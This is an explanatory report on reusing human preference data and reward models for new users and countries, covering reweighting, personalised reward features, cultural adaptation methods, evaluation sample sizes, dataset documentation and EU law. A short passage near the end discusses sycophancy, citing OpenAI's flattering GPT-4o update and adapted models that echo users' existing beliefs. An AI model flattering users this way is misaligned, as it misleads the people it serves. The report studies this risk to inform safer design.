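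Learning the weights takes a lot of computing because it requires repeated training runs. However, weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. A simple rule, trained to predict a comparison's weight from its text, could then weight new data without repeating the process.

Reweighting can make AI labels more useful too. Driss and colleagues relabeled the Arena comparisons with Gemini 3 Flash, whose labels matched the human votes 68% of the time. With equal weights, adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human votes did no better than the human votes alone, but with learned weights the mixture did better than either source alone.

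These experiments changed the subject and the quality of the labels but did not test a population with different tastes. Adapting to such a population is harder, because a weight changes how much a vote counts but not which answer won. Suppose again that 80% of source raters prefer A to B and only 30% of target users do. To reproduce the target's preference, each vote for B would have to count (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 9.3 times as much as a vote for A. If every source rater had chosen A, no weights could make the data favor B. The developer would have to reverse labels, as Movva and colleagues did with Arena's votes on refusals, or collect new ones.

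### Shared features with personal weights

Reweighting produces one reward model for everyone in the target group. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each user a separate score for the same answer:

score for user h = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

All users share the same features, but each has their own weights. The developer fits both to comparisons from many raters, without anyone having to name the features. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, perhaps 32 numbers, to a few of that person's choices.

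Suppose answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while answer B scores 1 for each. A user who weights detail at 1 and warmth at 0.2 gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1.2, and so prefers A. A user with the weights reversed, using the same two features, gives A 0.4 and B 1.2, and so prefers B.

If people everywhere judged answers by the same features, the case for reusing preference data would be strong. A reward model could learn to recognise detail and warmth from American comparisons, and Brazilian users would only have to show how much they care about each.

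*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) seems to support adapting borrowed data cheaply. It reports that 21 types of preference capture more than 89% of the variation between individuals, but its method did not measure that variation. The researchers gave GPT-4o 18,319 English votes from Chatbot Arena and asked it to suggest why each voter had chosen the winner. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels and merged them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, and these covered 89% of the original labels.

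The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, which almost everyone wants, so they are of little use for learning how people differ. The 1% threshold would also remove a preference that matters a lot to a small group. When 50 people in the US were asked to explain other people's votes, they chose "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. This is evidence that the categories describe English-speaking Arena voters, but it doesn't show that the same list would work for people in another country or for another product.

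### Simulated users and real ones

An earlier method, variational preference learning, also adapts to a user from a few comparisons. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder, a network that estimates what type of user someone is from several of their choices. The reward model takes this estimate as an extra input. They reported that the method predicted divergent preferences 10–25% better than existing methods.

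Barreto and colleagues tested their own method on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 traits such as length and the number of adverbs. Given ten choices from a new user, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, and with 30 it adapted well. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given ten choices in the prompt.

The result depended on knowing which rater made each choice. When the researchers learned the features without that information and then fitted personal weights, the model did no better than one that treated everyone alike. A developer therefore can't expect to learn useful personal features from HH-RLHF, whose public files don't identify the raters.

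Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of raters affects the result. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the main term in their bound on the error is proportional to:

√((variation within a rater / n + variation between raters) / m)

More comparisons from the same people reduce only the variation within a rater, so a developer needs more people to reduce the variation between raters. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different randomly chosen person. But the bound applies only when the raters come from the same population as the future users, so it gives no guarantee when a developer reuses American comparisons in Brazil.

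Real raters have been harder to adapt to than simulated ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) divided each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, and measured what each contributed. The study used data from 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 in the English part of Community Alignment, and started from an existing Skywork reward model.

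In Community Alignment, the adapted model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the original, but all of this gain came from the shared weights. Removing the personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, which was within the margin of error. The result was the same for people who had made more than 200 comparisons. When the model was adapted to 60 new people, personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five comparisons per person, and even with 50 they were no better than the shared weights.

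The raters may still have had different tastes. When Eldagla and colleagues added strong artificial preferences to the PRISM data, their method detected them and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences may be weaker than the artificial ones, or people may be too inconsistent for the method to detect them. The Skywork model's internal representation, which the researchers did not retrain, may also leave out the qualities on which people differ.

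Eldagla and colleagues also cast doubt on the higher accuracy reported for LoRe, a similar method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025. LoRe's code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, the same as the unadapted reward model's.

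The shared weights were useful, and they worked as well for new people in Community Alignment as for those in the training data. But shared weights learned from a different dataset, PRISM, did worse on Community Alignment than the original reward model. For now, a developer with some comparisons from target users would do better to pool them and train one model than to fit separate weights for each person.

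### When the features are missing

Personal weights can't help when the model never learned the relevant feature from the old data. For example, a model trained only on secular answers may have no feature for religious comfort, and so no weight to raise for a grieving user who wants it.

Fitting weights to this user's choices could even make the answers worse. If the religious answers the user chose happened to be longer, the model might increase the weight on length and then give them long secular answers. More choices of the same kind would reinforce this mistake.

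Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add their own features, such as a separate score for factual accuracy. A score for religious comfort would work the same way if the developer knew that some users wanted it. Otherwise, the developer needs new comparisons in which the answers differ on the missing quality.

### Adapting a reward model to one country

A developer may have a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons from a target country, more than a single user could provide but less than a full dataset. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) tested how to use such data. They started from an existing reward model, which they call the global model, and trained a separate version for each of seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

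Their method, SCPO, uses the global model to sort the new comparisons in two steps. It first drops most comparisons where the global model already agrees with the rater, because these show nothing distinctive about the country. It then weights the others:

weight = e^((global score of chosen answer − global score of rejected answer) / β), up to a maximum of 1

When β is 1, a comparison gets a weight of 0.67 if the global model gave the rater's choice a 40% chance, but only 0.11 if it gave that choice a 10% chance. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement with the global model probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, whereas a strong one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view.

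The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of other people from the same country. The researchers used two global models, an older one from the OpenAssistant project and a newer one from Tulu 3.

| Training | OpenAssistant, average of seven countries | OpenAssistant, Mexico | Tulu 3, average of seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
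| Filtering only | 46.9% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 56.8% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The claim that SCPO improves accuracy by up to 7 points comes from Mexico, which had the largest gain over ordinary training, at 6.7 points. Tuned settings removed most of Mexico's advantage, and the average gain with them was 1.3 points. With the older model, SCPO beat ordinary training in six of the seven countries, but only if the best version is chosen separately for each country. With the newer Tulu model, the best version was only 0.1 points better than ordinary training.

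The results for single countries are also uncertain because there were few participants. The researchers included countries with more than 20 people and kept 15% of each country's participants for testing, which would be four or five people in a country with 30.

The bigger problem is that SCPO gives the least weight to the strongest disagreements with the global model. Those are the cases where a borrowed reward model is most clearly wrong for its new users, unless the labels are mistakes. On pairs where the older global model and the country's raters disagreed, the tuned version matched the raters' choice only 29% of the time, about the same as after ordinary training. Oh and colleagues don't regard a low score here as a failure, because they want to avoid a model that learns only a country's most unusual choices. Filtering without weighting produced such a model, which matched the raters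 on 63% of disputed pairs but did worse than guessing overall.

A single label can't show whether a strong disagreement with the global model is a mistake or a widely shared preference. To tell, the developer would have to ask several people from the country to judge the same pair. If most of them also disagreed with the model, the developer would have a good reason to give that comparison full weight.

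Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with national survey answers in four countries where SCPO had done well. Agreement rose from about 83% to 92% in Chile, Mexico and Canada but fell slightly in Australia. This measure depends partly on how far apart the scores are, as it does in the survey audits of ready-made reward models.

### Turning survey answers into comparisons

Most countries have no preference data, but many have survey data on values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, to create about 500,000 comparisons for 20 countries. They chose 100 respondents from each country to match its population on sex, age and education.

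For each respondent, the researchers gave a language model their demographic details and answers to related questions, such as how important family, work and leisure are. The model generated a situation in which those values would matter, along with one reply that fitted the answers and one that didn't, then expanded both into full chat replies. The researchers used only questions about what people should do, leaving out those about personal habits or whether elections are fair.

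The survey respondents never saw these comparisons, so PLURAL borrows their judgements for a new purpose. The comparisons kept some of the information in the survey answers. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% using the generated comparisons.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries. They tested these models on 900 dilemmas from a different study of national cultures, and a language model scored the answers. Training brought the models 16% to 28% closer to the national profiles. Telling the original model where the user was from brought it only 1% to 6% closer. This is consistent with the weak results from steering reward models with a description of the user.

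People in three countries also compared the PLURAL models with the original Llama model. The probability that they chose the PLURAL model was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. The Brazilian result was not statistically significantly different from an even split. When the comparison was with a model trained on Community Alignment, the probability was 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, and only the Indian result was significant.

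Evaluators judged which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, so these figures don't show that people liked the PLURAL models more. An Indian evaluator could call an answer typical of India and still prefer the other one. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' cultural scores differed most, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

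Training with DPO also made the countries' models too similar, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles. Training the model to imitate the preferred replies instead preserved 30%, so the training method causes at least part of the loss.

The alternative is to ask people directly. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues collected human judgements of 31,700 responses to 3,490 questions about particular cultures. They found that a modest amount of good data from native raters improved several models' cultural awareness. A project of that size costs more than generating comparisons from a survey, but it records what people thought of actual answers.

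### Stereotypes and sparse data

Adapting a model to a country risks treating everyone there alike. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities and encourage the idea that a culture has one fixed character. An average leaves out a lot, since Saakyan and colleagues found far more variation within cultural zones than between them.

Zhang and colleagues' work on the CARB benchmark found that reward models may also score responses more on surface signs of a culture than on cultural substance. A chat model trained with such a reward could learn to mention festivals and family honour to every Indian user, even when the user only asks for help with a spreadsheet.

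But leaving the model unadapted applies the source raters' tastes to everyone. Agarwal and colleagues recognise both risks and leave open when a model should express a country's typical values. A reasonable compromise is to use national data where an answer depends on local customs or institutions, but avoid guessing a person's religion or politics from their location.

Learning from each person's own choices would avoid national stereotypes, but most people provide very little data. Suppose a user prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time. In five comparisons, there is a 16% chance that they will choose the longer answer more often. With 25 comparisons, the chance falls to about 2%, but a real model has to estimate many traits at once.

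Newer methods are designed to get more from limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes how to estimate a new user's weights in one step, without further training. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups people with similar preferences, so that the model can use the group's preferences when a user has given little feedback. This brings back some of the risk of stereotyping, although the groups are based on preferences rather than nationality. Adaptation can also reduce accuracy, as it did for two of the methods tested in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) after they adapted to 50 examples from simulated users.

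### Echo chambers and safety rules

A model that adapts successfully could tell people mainly what they already believe. If someone usually chooses answers that agree with them, the model will learn to reward agreement. The person will then see fewer opposing views, so their later choices will give less evidence that they might have valued one. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that approval can be a poor guide even without personal weights. Oh et al. warn that people could use the same methods to tailor persuasion or misinformation to a region.

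The studies described here adapted a model once and did not follow users over time, so it is uncertain how serious the risk of echo chambers would be. The risk also depends on what the model adapts. Shorter answers or a more formal tone are unlikely to create an echo chamber, so a developer could let users' choices affect style while keeping the same standard of accuracy for everyone.

Safety rules need similar protection. PLURAL is designed to preserve respondents' values, so if a survey respondent said that bribery can be justified or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues found that training barely changed the models' answers on gender equality, and suggest that Llama's existing safety training may have limited the change. They leave developers to decide whether a model that did change would represent a culture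 or reproduce a harmful bias.

SCPO's weighting doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on how strongly a preference conflicts with a global model, not on how harmful the preference is. It could suppress a harmless local preference and keep a dangerous one that conflicts only mildly with the global model.

Adding a safety score to the personal features isn't enough either. Suppose an unsafe answer loses 3 points for safety but is one unit blunter than the safe answer. For a user whose weight on bluntness is 4, the unsafe answer scores one point higher. A safer design first removes answers that break the rules, then uses personal preferences only to rank the rest.

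## What should be checked and recorded before reuse?

A developer can measure how well a borrowed reward model suits its users before training a chat model with it. (A developer who has only the comparisons trains a reward model on them first.) The test has four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the target product, or from a small pilot if the product hasn't launched.
2. Generate two responses to each prompt with the chat model that needs training.
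3. Ask target users which response they prefer, and show some of the pairs to a second user.
4. Compare the reward model's accuracy on these choices with the rate at which two users agree.

Without knowing how often users agree with each other, a reader can't tell whether an accuracy of 65% is poor or close to the best possible. If two users agree on 68% of pairs, the highest achievable accuracy is between 68% and 80%. A reward model that scores 60% is then at least 8 points below that maximum, which is a clear warning. One that scores 72% could be at the maximum or up to 8 points below it. Always picking the longer response is a useful baseline because it is easy to apply to the same pairs.

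The developer should also show some pairs to the same user twice, a few weeks apart, to check whether their answers are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often answer without having a real opinion in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so adding more labels would not cancel them out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That doesn't prove the new verdicts are better, since people with weak but real preferences also contradict themselves. A developer can report the result with and without the inconsistent users.

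### How many comparisons?

The sample size depends on the accuracy the developer expects, p, and the margin of error it will accept, m. For 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

At 70% accuracy, a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.000625 ≈ 1,300 comparisons, compared with about 320 for a margin of 5 points.

The formula treats every comparison as independent, which is wrong if a few people supply most of them. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues. At that rate, about 20 people would supply all 1,300, and the result would depend heavily on who they were. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of comparisons per person and ρ is how correlated the reward model's results are across one person's comparisons. If ρ is 0.05, the developer needs about 1,900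 comparisons with 10 per person, but about 5,600 with 67 per person.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in real ratings. The best number of raters for the DICES safety data rose from 40 to 100 on one measure when the calculation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

Each group that the developer reports separately needs its own sample of at least 1,300 comparisons, so five groups need at least 6,500. If the developer collects only 1,300 in total, at random from all users, a group that makes up a tenth of users will supply about 130, and its margin of error will be 8 points. Each group also needs its own agreement rate, which has a margin of about 5 points when it is based on 300 pairs that two users have judged.

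### Finding the cause of a bad result

The full test changes the prompts, the responses and the raters at once. If the reward model does badly, the developer can run smaller tests that add the changes one at a time.

| What target users compare | What has changed since the original data | Likely cause if accuracy first drops here |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses to old prompts | Raters | Target users judge answers differently |
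| The old models' responses to new prompts | Raters and prompts | The reward model handles the new requests badly |
| The current chat model's responses to new prompts | Raters, prompts and responses | The reward model misjudges the new model's answers |

At each stage, the developer should compare accuracy with how often users agree with each other on the same pairs. Two good answers are harder to choose between than a good one and a bad one, so agreement may fall along with accuracy.

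*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured reward models' accuracy and calibration after changing the prompts, the responses or both. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) changed the prompts by moving from Reddit posts to news articles with the same labellers. In a separate test, it changed the responses by using new answers from Llama 3 models and kept GPT-4 as the judge. In both tests, the implicit reward from DPO was less accurate than a separate reward model. The tests used a small Gemma model, but they suggest that a developer who plans to use DPO should test the implicit reward as well.

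A developer can find some problems before paying for labels. Movva and colleagues' method can list how the responses in each pair differ, so the developer can see whether the pairs vary on the qualities that matter to its users. Of the 47 features that predicted raters' choices, three outside researchers rated 41 as helpful.

### What the test misses

Users can't rate an answer lower for a harm they don't notice. Someone who asks about a medicine may prefer a clear, friendly answer that leaves out a dangerous interaction, and a reward model that predicts this choice will pass a test based on user preferences. Users may also notice a harm and not mind it, especially if it falls on someone else. Movva and colleagues judged three of the five traits with the largest effects on Chatbot Arena votes to be potentially unsafe. The developer therefore needs a separate safety test, in which specialists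 judge answers against a written policy.

The test also covers only the kinds of answer the chat model already produces. If none of its answers include religious comfort, users can't choose one that does. The developer can add deliberately varied answers, but should report the results for those answers separately because the added answers don't represent the model's normal output.

The developer also learns little from ordinary pairs about what happens when a model is optimised against the reward model. To check this, the developer can use the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and ask users to compare it with a random one. About 400 comparisons give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If users don't prefer the selected response, training against the reward model is unlikely to help them.

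Raters can agree closely and still share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters working under the same stressful conditions may all start to favour certain answers, such as emotionally intense ones. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare chat replies. Users who label a few pairs in their own time are less exposed to this problem than full-time workers.

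### What the record should contain

A later developer can repeat these checks only if the original developer kept good records. For example, the check in the second row of the table above requires knowing which models wrote the old responses.

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements as a standard record for datasets. Gebru and colleagues also proposed a standard record, the datasheet, which describes a dataset's composition, collection, intended uses and licence. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) includes a short data statement, which records that the researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, half of them men and half women, and paid them at least £16 an hour.

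A record for preference data needs some further details:

| Field | What to record | What it helps a later developer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | Countries, languages, recruitment, pay, and the share of labels from the busiest raters | Whose judgements dominate |
| Instructions | The exact wording, plus any training or screening | Whether raters chose what they liked or what they were told to choose |
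| Candidate generator | Model versions, sampling settings and any request for varied answers | Which preferences the pairs can measure |
| Date | When people wrote the prompts and compared the answers | Whether the answers resemble those of current models |
| Purpose | The original product, and uses to avoid | Whether a choice meant "good" or only "less bad" |
| Known conflicts | Topics on which groups of raters, or other datasets, disagree | What could go wrong in a mixture |

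If a language model did the labelling, the record should give its exact version, prompt and settings. A reward model's card should name its base model and give the size of every dataset in its training mixture. Shen and colleagues recommend that creators of new datasets report how much accuracy the full dataset adds over a tenth or a quarter of it. Developers could use that figure to judge whether a small sample is enough.

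### How complete are current records?

Some preference datasets come with good records. Zhang and colleagues published the exact instructions given to Community Alignment's raters, which told them to follow their own opinions instead of an outside standard. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports the age, gender, ethnicity, income and education of its raters. All lived in the UK and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were white, so a developer in India could see how far the raters differed from its users.

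Papers rarely give such detail. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information about 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1%, gave the raters' language proficiency for 24.0% and described their training for 18.7%. These figures may overstate how often papers report such details, because the researchers searched for papers that emphasised human labelling.

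Dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, have similar gaps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found information about the raters in only 12% of them. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) surveyed 7,433 descriptions and found that advice on using the data made up 2.1% of the text. It also found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

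*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models but described their quality as highly uneven. These surveys cover models and datasets of every kind, so preference datasets and reward models could be better or worse documented than average.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to match data to its users. Article 10 covers the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use as far as the system's purpose requires. Providers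 must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure. For preference data, these would include the assumption that the answer people choose is the better one.

Article 10 lists labelling among the practices that providers must manage, so comparisons that a provider uses to train a high-risk system appear to fall within it, although it doesn't mention preference data by name. The provider's duties are less clear when it builds the system on another company's chat model and never sees the comparisons used to train that model. An ordinary chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so most reuse of preference data falls outside Article 10.

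The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed it mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready.

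A different rule already applies to general-purpose models. Their developers must publish a summary of their training data, including the data used for alignment. However, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. For a developer that used a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. HH-RLHF contains roughly 50 million, judging by the typical length of its helpfulness comparisons. Developers must also describe human-labelled data they commissioned, but the template has no field for who the raters were or what instructions they received.

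### Licences and personal data

A licence label alone does not show that a developer may use a dataset. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets whose labels named one of three common permissive licences. Of these, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, which contains the permission and its conditions. Jewitt and colleagues argue that this leaves reuse legally uncertain. Only 27.59% of the models trained on datasets with complete notices kept those notices. A developer who combines several datasets should therefore save the licence files and notices for each one.

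AI-generated labels can carry further restrictions. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. An open licence on the dataset doesn't necessarily settle whether such terms also bind someone who downloads the labels from a third party.

Before reusing labels from human raters, a developer should check what the raters consented to. Raters who agreed to help a university study disagreement may not have agreed to train a commercial assistant. A rater's choices are also personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if someone can link them to an identifiable person. An organisation that collected such data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one.

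Reporting results by group makes this harder, because data about religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation has special protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, but Cooley points out that the use must still be strictly necessary. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against collecting unnecessary sensitive details in response to demands for better records. A dataset's creators can limit the privacy risk by replacing names with random identifiers and publishing sensitive details only as totals for large groups. *TEDI* (2025), a checklist for dataset records, includes a process for removing individual entries, which raters would need if they withdrew.

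### The case against heavy requirements

Testing a single group is cheap compared with collecting a new dataset. If each comparison takes five minutes, 1,300 take about 108 hours. At Community Alignment's rates of $28 to $90 an hour, that costs between $3,000 and $10,000, before recruitment and management. But a product with ten languages and five groups in each would need 65,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as PRISM contains. At the lowest rate, these would cost about $150,000, which is probably too much for a volunteer project, though a large company could easily afford it.

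Keeping records takes much less work when the developer does it during collection, because the people running the project already know the instructions, the pay and the models they used. Missing details can be impossible to reconstruct later, as with the rater identifiers in HH-RLHF.

Small organisations have also published summaries under the EU's rule. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five such documents in January 2026. Three came from open projects: Switzerland's Apertus, Poland's Bielik and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. These companies may have been waiting for enforcement to begin in August 2026, but cost alone can't explain why they hadn't published summaries when smaller organisations had.

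A stronger objection is that compulsory records can be uninformative. The weakest of the five documents was the one for Phi-4, in which Microsoft answered a question about data sources with an assurance that it follows the law. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that a reporting checklist introduced in 2022 had immediately led to substantially better research papers. Requiring a few specific facts, such as the number of raters in each country, would leave less room for vague answers.

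Strict requirements could do the most harm in languages with few speakers. A developer may be unable to recruit 130 Maltese speakers to make ten comparisons each, let alone enough for separate results by age or region. If it must fully test English comparisons before reusing them, it may leave Maltese speakers without an aligned model. Yet in the CroCo experiments, a reward model trained on English appeared to improve a chat model's Maltese, although only an AI judge checked the answers.

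A small test is still possible in such cases. Labelling one hundred comparisons would take about eight hours. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be 9 points, which is small enough to show that the reward model does better than guessing but too large to detect a loss of 5 points.
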